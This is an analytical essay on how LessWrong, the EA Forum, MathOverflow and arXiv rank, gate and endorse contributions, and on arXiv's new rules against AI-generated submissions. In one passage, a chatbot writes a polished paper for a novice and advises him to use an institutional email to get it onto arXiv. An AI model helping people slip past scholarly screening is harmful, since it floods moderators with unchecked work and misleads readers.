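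LessWrong users vote every year on the best posts from an earlier year, which gives some direct evidence on whether established users have different tastes. For posts from 2020, the LessWrong team compared the results for all voters with those for voters who had at least 1,000 karma. The two top tens were almost the same, but the winners differed. The winner among all voters was a post about estimating the risk of catching COVID, while high-karma voters chose a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. Members of the Alignment Forum also strongly preferred the AI report.

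This suggests that the weights rarely determine whether a post counts as good, but can push AI research to the top. The comparison probably understates how much tastes differ, because people who take part in an annual review are already quite involved in the site. It would include few newcomers whose votes count for one point or not at all.

### Do early votes change later ones?

Weighted votes matter more if readers copy the votes they can already see. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested this herding by randomly giving comments on a news site a first upvote or downvote. According to the abstract, which Gwern quotes in *LW anchoring experiment*, a first upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. After a first downvote, other users tended to correct the score. The herding effect varied by topic.

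Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) had found something similar for music. They let more than 14,000 people download songs by unknown bands. Some saw no download counts, while others were split into eight groups and saw how often their own group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the hits bigger and less predictable, since different songs succeeded in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. The effect was stronger when the researchers listed songs in order of downloads, which is closer to how a forum's front page works.

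Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger (2017) ran a test on Reddit similar to the 2013 one. A random upvote raised the final scores of posts but not of comments. A random downvote lowered the scores of both, so Reddit's users did not correct it as the news site's users had. A newcomer's chance of recovering from an unfair first downvote may therefore depend on the site.

In 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that the first comment on high-scoring posts often began with "Upvoted". These comments might have raised the scores, or the posts might simply have been good enough to prompt them. Gwern, a pseudonymous researcher and blogger, created a second account to run a small experiment. Whenever Gwern published a post, a coin toss determined whether this account would comment that it had upvoted or downvoted the post, with a stock reason such as "not enough math". The account didn't actually vote. A few other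 authors joined in, and Gwern recorded each post's karma a month later.

The eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma, and the nine with a negative one averaged 21. One very popular post accounted for much of the gap, and without it the positive group averaged 33. The difference was not statistically significant with or without that post. With only 17 posts, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence for or against an effect.

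Readers' votes on the comments themselves gave a clearer result. Positive comments averaged near zero and negative ones about −6, although both were equally mindless. Gwern took this to mean that LessWrong was hostile to badly thought-out criticism but not to empty praise. This fits the double standard for weak comments that Raymond Arnold described. However, Gwern's fake critics attacked only individual posts, not the site's consensus.

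Some LessWrong users vote to move a post's visible score closer to the total they think it deserves, which works against herding. One user strongly downvoted a post that they would have given an ordinary upvote if its score had been lower. Someone who had interviewed users guessed that 30% to 60% of them thought about karma this way. If that's right, an undeserved early lead should shrink as more people vote, at least if enough of them still see the post.

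Exposure may be the bigger problem. Someone working on the EA Forum doubted that hiding the scores of new posts would help much, because they thought the number of chances a post got to collect votes before it dropped off the front page mattered more. With the Hacker News values in the ranking formula, a 25% gain in karma keeps a post above a given score for only about 13% longer. In the example, the three strong votes kept the decision theory post up about twice as long as its rival.

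### Topics on which everyone has an opinion

In early 2023, two members of the EA Forum's team argued that karma favors posts that everyone has an opinion on. All ten of the highest-scoring posts of 2022 were about the effective altruism community, although community posts received less than a third of the year's karma.

On the EA Forum, posts about the community can earn more karma than technical posts even if readers don't value them more. Users have different specialties, such as animal welfare or forecasting, but they all belong to the community and feel able to judge a post about it. Since most votes are upvotes, a post that more people vote on usually ends up with more karma. Suppose a forum has 1,000 readers, all of whom can judge a post about the community, but only 50 of whom can judge a technical post about forecasting. One in ten of those who can judge a post votes on it, and each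 vote is worth one point. If 70 people upvote the community post and 30 downvote it, it ends up with 40 karma. If all five voters upvote the forecasting post, it ends up with only 5 and drops off the front page much sooner, despite having no downvotes.

The two team members feared that this would also affect what people write. They imagined an author who posts about a problem with randomized trials and gets a little appreciation, then quickly writes a complaint about the forum's font and gets far more karma. After a few such experiences, the author might conclude that the community cares more about fonts. Newcomers could get the same impression, since people judging the forum often start with its top posts.

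Karma from a popular post about the community also counts toward the strength of its author's later votes, so people can gain influence over how technical posts rank by writing about subjects that require no technical knowledge. Some users wanted karma from community posts to count for less or not at all. One user objected that a careful critique of an effective altruism organization would then earn its author nothing.

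Other users questioned whether the ranking needed fixing. One asked who the team was to decide which posts were more important. Another thought high karma was useful because ordinary readers could use it to find interesting, accessible posts, and said that most users would never be qualified to judge the quality of a niche post. This user believed that high karma rarely went to bad posts but that many good posts scored low. Both sides could accept this, but they disagreed about whether overlooking those good posts did enough harm to justify changing the ranking.

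A third defense was that specialist work might be better off elsewhere. An economist who posts about development on the EA Forum will get much of their feedback from students and AI researchers, though other development economists could judge the work better. The user who made this argument acknowledged that it is weaker for AI safety, since a large share of the people in that field belong to the movement.

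### Karma compared with later judgement

A forum can check its karma scores by asking users years later which posts turned out to be valuable. *Karma Police* compares the EA Forum's top 371 posts by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, with the top 150 from the Decade Review, in which users scored older posts from −9 to +9. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The exact figure isn't very meaningful, because more than half of the review's top posts were not among the top 371 by karma, and the calculation assigned all of these to 1,000th place.

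*Karma Police* gives the current ranking a passing grade but still argues for a different one. It estimates that better ranking could bring anything from a $9 million loss to a $250 million gain, mostly through better-informed grants. Almost every input to that estimate was a guess, and a commenter who corrected one of them found a roughly even chance that the benefit would be close to zero.

LessWrong users made a similar comparison for posts from 2018 and found a correlation of 0.36 between karma and votes in the annual review, or 0.43 without one post that people had downvoted heavily because of its author. The relationship looked fairly steady up to about 150 karma and much less clear above that. One user saw this as weak evidence that the most popular posts had collected votes simply because they were already popular. But until June 2018 everyone had to vote at full strength, which could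 also have inflated the highest scores.

These reviews aren't independent tests of karma, because many of the people who vote in them also vote on posts' karma, and they are more likely to have read a post that spent a long time on the front page. Users nominated only 671 of the 4,826 posts written on LessWrong in 2024 (about 14%) for that year's review, according to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*. Only 363 people voted, and the team again weighted their votes by karma. A good post that nobody noticed when it was published probably wasn't nominated either. The relationship between karma and quality could therefore be weaker than the reviews suggest.

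Outside estimates of quality would avoid some of this, but few exist. *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma* compares karma with one researcher's estimates of impact for the first 10 winners of the EA Forum Prize. The correlation was 0.4, which could easily arise by chance with so few posts.

### A separate section for community posts

The EA Forum's team moved community posts into their own section of the front page in early 2023. *Design changes and the community section* reports that most feedback was very positive and that the team decided to keep the section. The section was collapsed by default, so readers had to click to see its posts.

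The team had worried most that this would hide discussions the community needed to have, such as what to learn from the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to the movement. That doesn't seem to have happened, since community posts remained among the most viewed and a discussion of a critical article in *TIME* drew 159 comments. But the team compared activity before and after the change instead of showing the new section to a random group of users, so it couldn't be sure what effects the section had.

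Criticism of the movement's organizations also tends to count as a community post. The team considered leaving organizations' own updates out of the community section, but decided against it because the updates would then have been easier to find than posts criticizing the same organizations. Newcomers are now less likely to see either kind of post, which the team intended because it thought community posts were less relevant to them. They may read about malaria and animal welfare for some time before learning that members disagree about how the movement is run.

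Users have suggested changing the voting system. One pointed out that 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes produce the same score as 20 upvotes and no downvotes, and proposed taking the percentage of upvotes into account. This would help specialist posts that nearly all their readers like but, as the user recognized, hurt controversial ones. For example, a well-argued attack on a popular view might rank lower because it drew many votes of both kinds.

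*Karma Police* favors changing whose votes count. Under one of its proposals, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the EA Forum, would choose about 50 trusted accounts, and readers could rank posts by those accounts' votes alone. This would be easy to build and might well help technical posts, but it would concentrate influence much more than the current weights do. Readers could instead choose whose votes they see. Volunteers have built a prototype of such a system, in which a reader's trust extends to the people they upvote and, in turn, to the people those users upvote. One critic pointed out that new users would have trouble getting their posts seen, because nobody trusts them yet.

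Someone working on the forum described a less drastic option: showing each user posts in a slightly different order, so that every new post gets enough views for its score to be informative. This would give specialist posts more time to reach the few people who can judge them, without reducing the weight of any reader's vote. Because the order would be partly random, the team could also measure how much of a post's karma comes from its position on the page.

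## MathOverflow: reputation points that unlock powers

On LessWrong and the EA Forum, users' votes count for more as they gain karma. MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, counts every vote equally and uses points, called reputation, to determine what else a user may do. Anyone can ask or answer questions from the start, and users gain other powers as people upvote their posts.

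A group of graduate students at Berkeley created MathOverflow, which went live in late September 2009. The Simons Foundation's *The Global Math Commons* (2011) reports that one of them, Anton Geraschenko, had been thinking for a couple of months about a mathematical version of Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, when Stack Overflow's developers offered to host such projects free. MathOverflow's *Help center* describes it as a nonprofit corporation, which since 2013 has used the Stack Exchange network, a family of question-and-answer sites on shared software.

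### What each score unlocks

New users start with 1 point. MathOverflow follows Stack Exchange's scale for established sites, apart from letting people with a single point take part in its discussion site, MathOverflow Meta. These are the main steps:

| Reputation | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ask, answer, and comment under one's own questions |
| 15 | Vote posts up, and flag them for attention |
| 50 | Comment on anyone's posts |
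| 125 | Vote posts down |
| 250 | See and cast votes to close one's own questions |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen anyone's question |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts, and vote to delete closed questions |

An upvote is worth 10 points, so five upvotes are enough to comment anywhere and about 300 are enough to vote to close questions. In May 2010 the average question drew 3.74 votes. If these had all been upvotes at today's rate, someone who only asked average questions would have needed to ask two to start commenting and about 80 to vote on closures. People who already have 200 points on another Stack Exchange site get a bonus of 100 points, which is enough to comment but not to downvote.

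MathOverflow users can look up how many reputation points each power requires, and they gain it automatically when they reach that score, without needing to know any member. Peter Hase, by contrast, never found out what record would have been good enough for the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum's predecessor, which MathOverflow's founders had advised, let its members decide who gained powers.

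Existing users still have a lot of influence, because points come from their votes. MathOverflow's *Privileges* describes reputation as points from "fellow users for posting helpful questions and answers". As with karma, specialists with few readers probably gain points slowly, and people who mostly ask questions others consider unsuitable may not gain any. The people who can vote to close questions have therefore mostly done well under the existing rules, and may be less inclined to change them.

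### A newcomer's question gets closed

Suppose Ines, an engineer, asks whether matrices of a certain form always have an inverse. Several users with over 3,000 points think a textbook would answer this and vote to close the question as not research level. Ines can't see their votes because that takes 250 points, though someone may warn her in a comment. Stack Exchange sites have traditionally required five votes to close a question, but a moderator can close one alone. Nobody can post a new answer to a closed question.

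Ines can edit the question to explain how it came up in her research and what she has tried. Users with 3,000 points can then vote to reopen it. Each of them can vote only once to close a question and once to reopen it, but a question can be closed and reopened more than once. She can also appeal on MathOverflow Meta, where a standing thread for requests to reopen or restore questions has drawn at least 118 answers. This appeal is public and requires no contacts, although the number of answers doesn't show how often appeals succeed.

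If the question really is too elementary, it belongs on Mathematics Stack Exchange, a sister site for people studying mathematics at any level. Users may move it there, or Ines can post it again herself. MathOverflow's scope page, *What topics can I ask about here?*, asks people not to post on both sites at once. It also says that many active users have had questions closed and that nobody will hold a closure against them.

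In one of the discussions collected under *Questions tagged [mathoverflow]* on the sister site, a user wondered whether their questions there were too difficult. They had considered trying MathOverflow but held back because they had once received a warning about an inappropriate question. Whatever they would have asked is a deterred contribution, and it left no trace on MathOverflow. Their request for advice received a score of −5.

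Redirection also works less well for questions that fall between the two sites. The sister site's scope page, *What to ask here*, suggests MathOverflow for research-level mathematics. Another user there had waited about two months for an answer, even after offering some of their points as a reward, and asked whether to try MathOverflow.

### The argument over scope

MathOverflow is meant for questions related to current research, from professional mathematicians, graduate students and undergraduates involved in research. An earlier version of its scope page listed "advanced undergraduates", which would have let in a strong student who was only taking courses.

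The main argument for a narrow scope, as for the Alignment Forum's closed membership, is that it keeps experts from leaving. According to MathOverflow, an expert should need very little effort to understand where the asker is stuck and point them in the right direction. The site attracted the experts it was meant for, but there seems to be no study of whether they would leave if it accepted easier questions.

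Users have objected that the research-level limit is hard to understand. One user complained in *Explanation of site scope in help center* that the standard reason for closing a question referred people to the help pages, which at the time contained only generic text and didn't mention research level. The current page does explain it. Another user thought "level" was the wrong test, since some questions on the sister site are quite sophisticated. They may be unsuitable for MathOverflow because known methods answer them, so the answers wouldn't belong in a research paper. But a newcomer often can't know whether a known method applies, and may be asking to find out.

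The rules are hardest on open-ended questions. MathOverflow's advice on writing questions lists "What is known about the X conjecture?" as too vague, but says it is fine to ask whether the conjecture is true in a particular situation. Well-known open problems are off-topic unless the asker has a specific question about them. The site is also not meant for announcing results or getting work checked. The scope page says the software is bad for discussions and "designed to minimize them", and suggests blogs or threaded forums instead.

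This means a mathematician can post a counterexample to a published claim but would have trouble arguing that a whole line of research is misguided, because nobody could give that argument a definite answer. Mathematicians can make that argument in plenty of other places, so the field may lose little. A similar rule would do more damage on a site like the Alignment Forum, where researchers often disagree about which questions are worth asking.

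MathOverflow tolerates occasional questions that ask for lists or are about how the profession works. It advises newcomers to avoid these until they know the community's quirks, so in practice experienced users have more freedom. It also encourages real names, and warns that moderators are much less likely to give pseudonymous users the benefit of the doubt if they get into trouble.

### Does reputation predict good contributions?

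*Predicting the Perceived Quality of Online Mathematics Contributions from Users' Reputations* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2011) tested whether people with more standing wrote posts that the site's users rated more highly. MathOverflow suited the test because many users gave their real names, so the researchers could look up how many papers they had published. The site had 3,470 active users at the time. The researchers sampled 953 questions and 1,213 answers from May 2010 and measured quality as upvotes minus downvotes.

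For each author, the researchers recorded published papers and MathOverflow points from just before that month. They also scored how confidently each post was worded and how central its author was in the network of people who answered each other. Together, the four measures explained about 40% of the variation in votes on questions, but only 7% for answers. Points and papers were the best predictors and were about equally strong. They were only moderately correlated (0.38), so some people with few papers had earned a good reputation on the site.

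The gap between questions and answers is probably partly due to who answers. The median answerer had 233 points and the median asker had 11, so people with few points seldom tried to answer. When they did, one clever idea could matter more than a long record. Readers also have many more questions than answers to choose from, and may open questions from people whose names they recognize.

That second possibility makes the 40% hard to interpret. The site displays points next to the author's name, so users may vote for a question because its author is eminent, an effect similar to herding. Tausczik and Pennebaker defended using votes as a measure because few people outside the site could judge research mathematics. They acknowledged that their data couldn't separate better posts from more generous judgements.

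The points may also affect how much people write. A later study, *Participation in an Online Mathematics Community* (Tausczik and Pennebaker, 2012), combined a survey with posting records and found that users behaved as if building a reputation was an important incentive.

### How a vague question becomes answerable

Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut (2014), in *Collaborative Problem Solving*, studied how questions on MathOverflow get solved. They picked questions at random from the site's public data of September 2011 and kept the first 150 that posed a specific research-level problem. Four coders who had studied mathematics at university classified the 737 comments, answers and edits. The researchers also interviewed 16 of the site's most active users, all of them men and nine of them professors.

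They then followed the score of the best answer to each question, hour by hour, for two days:

| What a contributor did | Share of questions | Change in the best answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Provided information | 91% | +0.35 within the hour |
| Critiqued an answer | 45% | No clear change at first, then +0.08 |
| Revised an answer | 43% | +0.51 within the hour |
| Clarified the question | 38% | Slightly down for two hours, then +0.16 |
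| Extended an earlier answer | 22% | +0.43 within the hour |

The best score rose by only 0.06 in an average hour, so these are fairly large changes. But all five kinds of contribution together explained just 3.3% of the variation, and the scores again came from users' votes. The more useful finding is that building on someone else's answer was linked to about as large a gain as providing something new, and that criticism was linked to a gain after a delay.

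Nine people contributed to one of the examples, which began with a question that was too broad. A user called A. Rex asked whether the theory of categories is decidable, meaning roughly whether a mechanical procedure could settle every statement in it. A professor commented that it wasn't obvious how to make this precise. Joel David Hamkins proposed two interpretations and answered both, François Dorais supplied an exact statement, and A. Rex rewrote the question to match. Hamkins and Dorais solved the general version, and the next day Bjorn Poonen, who knew more about the area, settled the specific case they had left open.

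As first written, the question arguably failed the site's own test, that it should be absolutely clear what would count as an answer. If users had closed it immediately, the comments might still have repaired it, but nobody could have posted the partial answers that helped clarify it. On the sampled questions, 81.5% of the activity took place in the first two days, so a question that reopens after a week may have missed most of the people who would have helped.

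The study can't show how often that happens, because the researchers deliberately left out questions that users had closed or redirected as too easy. The 2011 study covered all the posts in the public data for the month it examined. These probably included some closed questions, but the study didn't report on them separately. Neither study includes questions that people decided not to ask. The interviews don't make up for these omissions, since everyone interviewed had made at least 350 contributions.

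The public data also omits deleted posts. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) recovered some deleted answers from across the network by comparing two releases of the data. Of the 3.55 million answers in the September 2023 release, only 4,663 were gone by April 2024. But the comparison can't recover posts that users or moderators deleted before the first release, and people probably delete most bad posts soon after they appear.

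### AI-written answers and activity in 2026

MathOverflow's rule on AI is stricter about content than LessWrong's and more relaxed about wording. Under *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, as it stood in October 2025, mathematics that appears to be AI-generated will probably be deleted, and its author loses any reputation it earned. Repeat offenders risk suspension. Authors may use AI to translate or polish their writing, and the site strongly encourages them to disclose this. The policy seems unchanged since then.

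Taking back the points earned from AI answers protects the quality of answers, and it also keeps people from pasting in AI answers until they have enough reputation to close other people's questions.

One reason for the policy is that AI couldn't consistently answer the kind of question people ask on MathOverflow. That is out of date now that AI systems prove research-level results. A reason that has held up better, which a LessWrong moderator also gave, is that people can use AI tools themselves and come to MathOverflow for an expert's opinion. Even a correct AI proof takes an expert's time to check, and the person who pasted it in may not be able to answer questions about it.

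There seems to be no published count of MathOverflow's questions for 2026. It received about 32 a day in May 2010 and had 22,531 in total by September 2011. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Stack Overflow, the programmers' site MathOverflow was modelled on, received 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The September 2026 figure is about what MathOverflow received in a month when it was less than a year old. Mathematicians may not have left MathOverflow in the same way, but if they have, closing a borderline question now does the site more harm than it did when there were plenty of others.

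Marco Trombetti, a professor in Naples, built a forum for some of the mathematics that MathOverflow excludes. People post AI-generated proofs there for others to check, correct and explain. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) describes submitting several AI-generated papers that claim to solve known problems in group theory, without having checked every detail. Those posts would break MathOverflow's rule on AI and its older rules against announcing results and asking other people to check them.

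## arXiv: newcomers need an endorsement

MathOverflow discourages people from announcing results there, and most mathematicians announce them on arXiv instead. arXiv is a repository where researchers post preprints, which are papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991. It received about 10 submissions a month at the time, according to arXiv's *spinout faq*. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026.

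arXiv is far larger than the forums described so far, and it has no votes or replies. But a newcomer often needs an insider's support, as an outsider does on the Alignment Forum. arXiv also tightened this requirement on two known dates, which makes a natural experiment possible. The rule matters for alignment research too, because arXiv gives people outside the Alignment Forum another way to reach the field.

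### How a newcomer gets an endorsement

An endorsement is mainly a check on the person submitting. arXiv introduced the system in 2004 to confirm that submitters belong to the scientific community, at much lower cost than peer review. Volunteer moderators still look at each paper and can reject one by an endorsed author.

arXiv's instructions for mathematicians, *Math Endorsement*, describe the steps:

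1. The newcomer starts a submission and chooses a category. arXiv then emails a link that the newcomer can forward to a possible endorser.
2. The newcomer looks for someone eligible, ideally a person they know, such as a thesis advisor. Failing that, they can open the arXiv page of a related paper and click a link that shows which of its authors can endorse.
3. They write to that person and may attach the paper. arXiv considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of people at once.
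4. One positive endorsement is enough for that category.

Endorsers must have posted papers in the area. In computer science the minimum is three, according to *Public ML Community Post*, in which a newcomer asks strangers for an endorsement. arXiv doesn't expect endorsers to read the paper closely or check that it is correct. But it asks them to refuse if the newcomer doesn't know the basic facts of the field or if the work has no connection to current research.

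That last condition could keep out some unusual work. But a newcomer with an unpopular argument needs to persuade only one of the many people who can endorse. On LessWrong, the same newcomer would have to get past a moderator and then persuade a good share of the voters.

Until late 2025, most newcomers didn't have to seek an endorsement, because an email address from a university or research institute was enough. arXiv ended this policy for mathematics on 10 December 2025 and for all other fields on 21 January 2026.

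| Newcomer's situation | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional email, no earlier paper in the area | Automatic endorsement in most fields | Must find an endorser |
| Institutional email, and has claimed a co-authored paper in the area | Automatic endorsement in most fields | Automatic endorsement |
| No institutional email | Had to find an endorser | Must find an endorser |

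The new rule therefore mostly affects students and researchers who belong to an institution but have no earlier arXiv paper in their area. People without an institution already needed an endorser.

### Why a university address stopped being enough

Singh (2025) recounts a story from Ginsparg, whose son asked a chatbot during a hike how to publicize a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references and explained how to submit it to arXiv. When the son asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, the chatbot advised him to register with an institutional email address.

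arXiv's moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts a day. Ginsparg called this "the one look approximation to peer review". A moderator who knew the field could quickly spot a paper claiming that Einstein was wrong without showing any awareness of why that was unlikely. Machine-written papers defeat this check because the abstract looks reasonable, and the gaps appear only when someone follows the argument. LessWrong's moderators had the same trouble with long, orderly first posts.

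Ginsparg also found that rejections had climbed since 2023, mainly because of new submitters. Papers from long-standing contributors had not got worse. Checking for an institutional email address did little to stop the new submitters, since alumni and hospital staff can have one too.

Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who chairs arXiv's editorial council, gave the reporter Nicola Jones similar reasons for the January change (Jones, 2026; full article in *Science*, Chinese translation by Zhang, 2026). Moderators had rejected about 4% of submissions for years, but Wijers put the rate at 10% to 12% by January 2026. One rejected paper had 50 sections in four pages, some with no real text. Wijers said almost all the AI-generated junk came from first-time submitters, many of them very junior researchers who perhaps wanted a publication for a job or graduate school application.

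Wijers also expected language models to improve until moderators could hardly tell fake papers from real ones. This is probably the best argument for endorsement, because a thesis advisor will still know whether a student did the work.

Brian Nosek runs the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that hosts several preprint servers. He thought the rule was reasonable for arXiv but warned that on smaller and newer servers it could exclude legitimate researchers without strong academic connections. The same warning applies to small forums, where a newcomer is less likely to know anyone who can vouch for them. The center has tried other solutions. Its general server stopped taking new submissions in August 2025 because most were poor, and its psychology server began checking papers before posting them instead of afterward.

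### Position papers and the one-year ban

arXiv had already put a different gate on two kinds of computer science paper. Since 31 October 2025, authors of review articles and position papers have had to show that a journal or conference accepted the work after peer review. A review article summarizes existing research, and a position paper argues for a view about the field. 404 Media, a technology news site, quoted a press release in which arXiv said that language models had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write", and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

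arXiv's peer-review requirement for position papers may affect dissent more than its endorsement requirement does. Someone who thinks a whole line of research is misguided would naturally write a position paper, but they now have to persuade reviewers, who probably work in that field, before arXiv will post it. Critics can still post an experiment or a proof without peer review, though not every good objection can take that form. There seem to be no figures on how many position papers the requirement has kept out.

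In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors in any field who submit text from a language model without checking it. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will post them. 404 Media quoted his examples of conclusive evidence, which include references to papers that don't exist, a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes, and a note to fill in a table with real numbers. A section chair has to confirm the evidence, and authors can appeal, according to The Next Web.

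Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, described the second part more mildly to CERN Courier (2026). He said arXiv would require peer review only in some cases, and would typically drop the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers. He also said arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. A newcomer could therefore lose access to arXiv because a colleague didn't check the references.

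arXiv still lets authors draft and edit with language models. It uses software to find suspect papers, but the ban itself requires proof that nobody checked the text. This is fairer to people who write in a second language than a rule against prose that sounds machine-written. It also misses a fluent, empty paper with real references.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), he pointed to an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references would appear on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few, authors would have little reason to worry. Anna Abalkina, another integrity researcher, welcomed the ban because she thought it was aimed mainly at paper mills, businesses that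 sell fake research.

### What happened to the number of newcomers

Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, used the two dates of the endorsement change to estimate its effect. Wang collected records of 3,021,763 arXiv papers and counted first-time uploaders each week in 143 subcategories over 94 weeks, from July 2024 to mid-April 2026. Wang then dropped weeks in which a subcategory had fewer than five papers, which left 10,754 weekly counts with an average of about 10 newcomers and 46 papers each.

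The main regression predicts the number of newcomers in a subcategory in a given week:

ln(expected newcomers) = β × Post + subcategory effect + month effect + ln(total papers)

"Post" is 0 before the new rule and 1 afterward, so β measures the change that came with the rule. The subcategory effect accounts for some subjects always attracting more newcomers, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all of arXiv in a particular month. The last term makes this a model of newcomers relative to all papers posted. Wang estimated β at −0.142 and calculated that newcomers fell by 13.3% (e^−0.142 is about 0.87). Three other versions of the model gave falls of 10.9% to 17.8%.

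The effect seemed to vary a lot between fields. The ranges in this table are rough 95% intervals calculated from Wang's standard errors:

| Field | Average co-authors per author | Estimated change in newcomers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative biology | 14.1 | −48.9% | −71% to −11% |
| Economics | 2.8 | −48.7% | −71% to −10% |
| Computer science | 13.9 | −21.4% | −29% to −14% |
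| Statistics | 3.8 | −11.5% | −34% to +18% |
| Mathematics | 2.4 | −6.2% | −24% to +15% |
| Physics | 89.6 | −6.1% | −16% to +5% |
| Electrical engineering | 8.6 | −5.1% | −29% to +27% |

Only the first three falls are statistically clear. The ranges for the other fields are wide enough to include a sizable fall, so these figures don't show that the rule had no effect on mathematics or physics.

The estimates for single fields also rely on much less than 94 weeks of data. Because the model gives each month its own effect, only a month with weeks both before and after the change can help estimate the rule's effect. For every field except mathematics, the only such month is January 2026. The 48.9% for quantitative biology therefore comes from comparing late January with early January in a handful of subcategories.

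Other evidence makes it more believable that the fall was real. New submitters in quantitative biology dropped from 3.3 a day before the change to 1.5 a day after it. Wang also tracked newcomers' weekly share of papers across all fields except mathematics. The share was steady before 21 January, then dropped at once and stayed about 19% lower on average until the data ended in April. If newcomers had only needed a few weeks to find an endorser, the share should have recovered.

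Wang's other tests complicate the results for physics and mathematics. Daily counts just before and after 21 January show an immediate fall of 20.0% in computer science and 18.6% in physics. The main estimate for physics is only 6.1%, and a later recovery doesn't easily explain the difference, because that estimate also depends on January. For mathematics, Wang compared newcomers with those in other fields during the six weeks when only mathematicians faced the new rule. The fall was 6.1%, about the same as in the main estimate, but unlike that estimate it was statistically clear. A small loss in mathematics therefore seems more likely than none.

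Wang counted the people who uploaded papers rather than the papers themselves, which can overstate the rule's effect. If a student's supervisor can already submit, the easiest response to the new rule is for the supervisor to upload their joint paper. The student then disappears from Wang's count, although arXiv still receives the paper. The count can also understate the effect, because it misses established authors who gave up on posting in a new area because they had no endorser there.

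### Do sparse networks explain the losses?

Wang attributes the differences between fields to newcomers finding endorsers through their co-authors. Someone in a large physics collaboration has dozens of colleagues who can endorse them, while an economist who works alone may have to write to strangers. If so, the fields where researchers have the fewest co-authors should have lost the most newcomers.

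The field averages don't support Wang's conclusion that sparse fields suffered most. Mathematics has the sparsest network in the table but lost few newcomers, while economics, with almost as sparse a network, lost about half. Quantitative biology and computer science have nearly the same average number of co-authors, but the estimated fall in biology was more than twice as large. Across the seven fields, the rank correlation between the average number of co-authors and the size of the fall is exactly zero. The estimates have wide ranges, so some of these differences could be chance, but that is also a problem for Wang's conclusion.

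Wang's main support for the explanation comes from a model that compares subcategories, which differ much more than whole fields do. In this model, losses were smaller where authors had more co-authors. The result was statistically clear when Wang treated the 143 subcategories as separate groups (p = 0.005), but not when Wang grouped them into the eight broader areas in which arXiv administers the rule (p = 0.098). The effect is also small, with a predicted fall of about 16% at the average for economics and about 9% at the average for physics. Even if density matters, it can't account for falls that range from 5% to 49%.

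Newcomers may depend more on whether the people they know use arXiv. A mathematics student may have no co-authors, but their advisor probably posts there regularly and can endorse them. An economics or biology professor may have published for decades without posting enough on arXiv to qualify as an endorser. This would explain why mathematics differs from economics, and Wang does describe economics and quantitative biology as peripheral to arXiv. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. Researchers could count the eligible endorsers in each newcomer's department and check whether the newcomers who disappeared were those with none.

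If a small forum required members to vouch for newcomers, the two explanations predict that the rule would affect different people. If getting an endorsement depends on co-authorship, the rule would be hardest on people who work alone. If it depends on who already uses the site, the rule would be hardest on disciplines that haven't yet joined, however well connected their members are to each other. That would be worse for a forum that wants ideas from outside its field.

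### Did the missing biologists go to bioRxiv?

Wang also argues that biologists whom arXiv turned away posted on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology that didn't change its rules. Its average daily submissions rose about 13%, from 178.2 before 21 January to 202.1 afterward. Wang reports a rise of 39.4%, using a model that adjusts for trends and days of the week.

There were too few displaced authors to explain the rise. arXiv lost about 1.8 newcomers a day in quantitative biology, while bioRxiv gained about 24 papers a day. Even if every missing newcomer had posted one paper on bioRxiv, they would account for only about one in 13 of the extra papers. That would have raised bioRxiv's total by only 1%, an increase hard to notice among ordinary daily changes.

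Most of the increase must have other causes. Boboris says that open repositories generally are receiving sharply more submissions per author. The comparison still helps rule out a general slump in biology as the reason for arXiv's loss, but it can't show whether the missing newcomers went to bioRxiv, submitted straight to journals, had a colleague upload the paper or gave up. Wang suggests that future research match authors across servers, which would help answer this.

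### Were the missing papers any good?

Wang concludes that the burden fell on "legitimate scholars" in sparsely connected fields, not on spammers. The data can't support that, because nobody knows who the missing newcomers were or what they would have posted. Hill and Shaw could examine the edits that wikis lost when they began to require accounts, but Wang had no similar way to measure the quality of the missing papers.

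The study counts only papers that appeared on arXiv, so moderators had already removed the most obvious junk both before and after the change. The estimated loss therefore consists mostly of papers that would have passed moderation, though some of these were probably fluent nonsense that moderators would have missed.

For the same reason, the study can't detect the main benefit arXiv hoped for. If endorsement deterred thousands of papers that moderators would have had to read and reject, Wang's data would show neither the papers nor the time saved.

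Although Wijers said that nearly all the junk came from newcomers, arXiv probably accepted most of what newcomers submitted. Newcomers uploaded about 21% of the papers in Wang's data. If arXiv receives 100 submissions and rejects 11, in line with Wijers's estimate, about 19 of the 89 it posts are from newcomers. Even if newcomers also wrote all 11 rejected papers, arXiv would have posted 19 of their 30 submissions, or nearly two-thirds. A rule that applies to every newcomer without an earlier paper therefore affects many people whose work arXiv used to accept.

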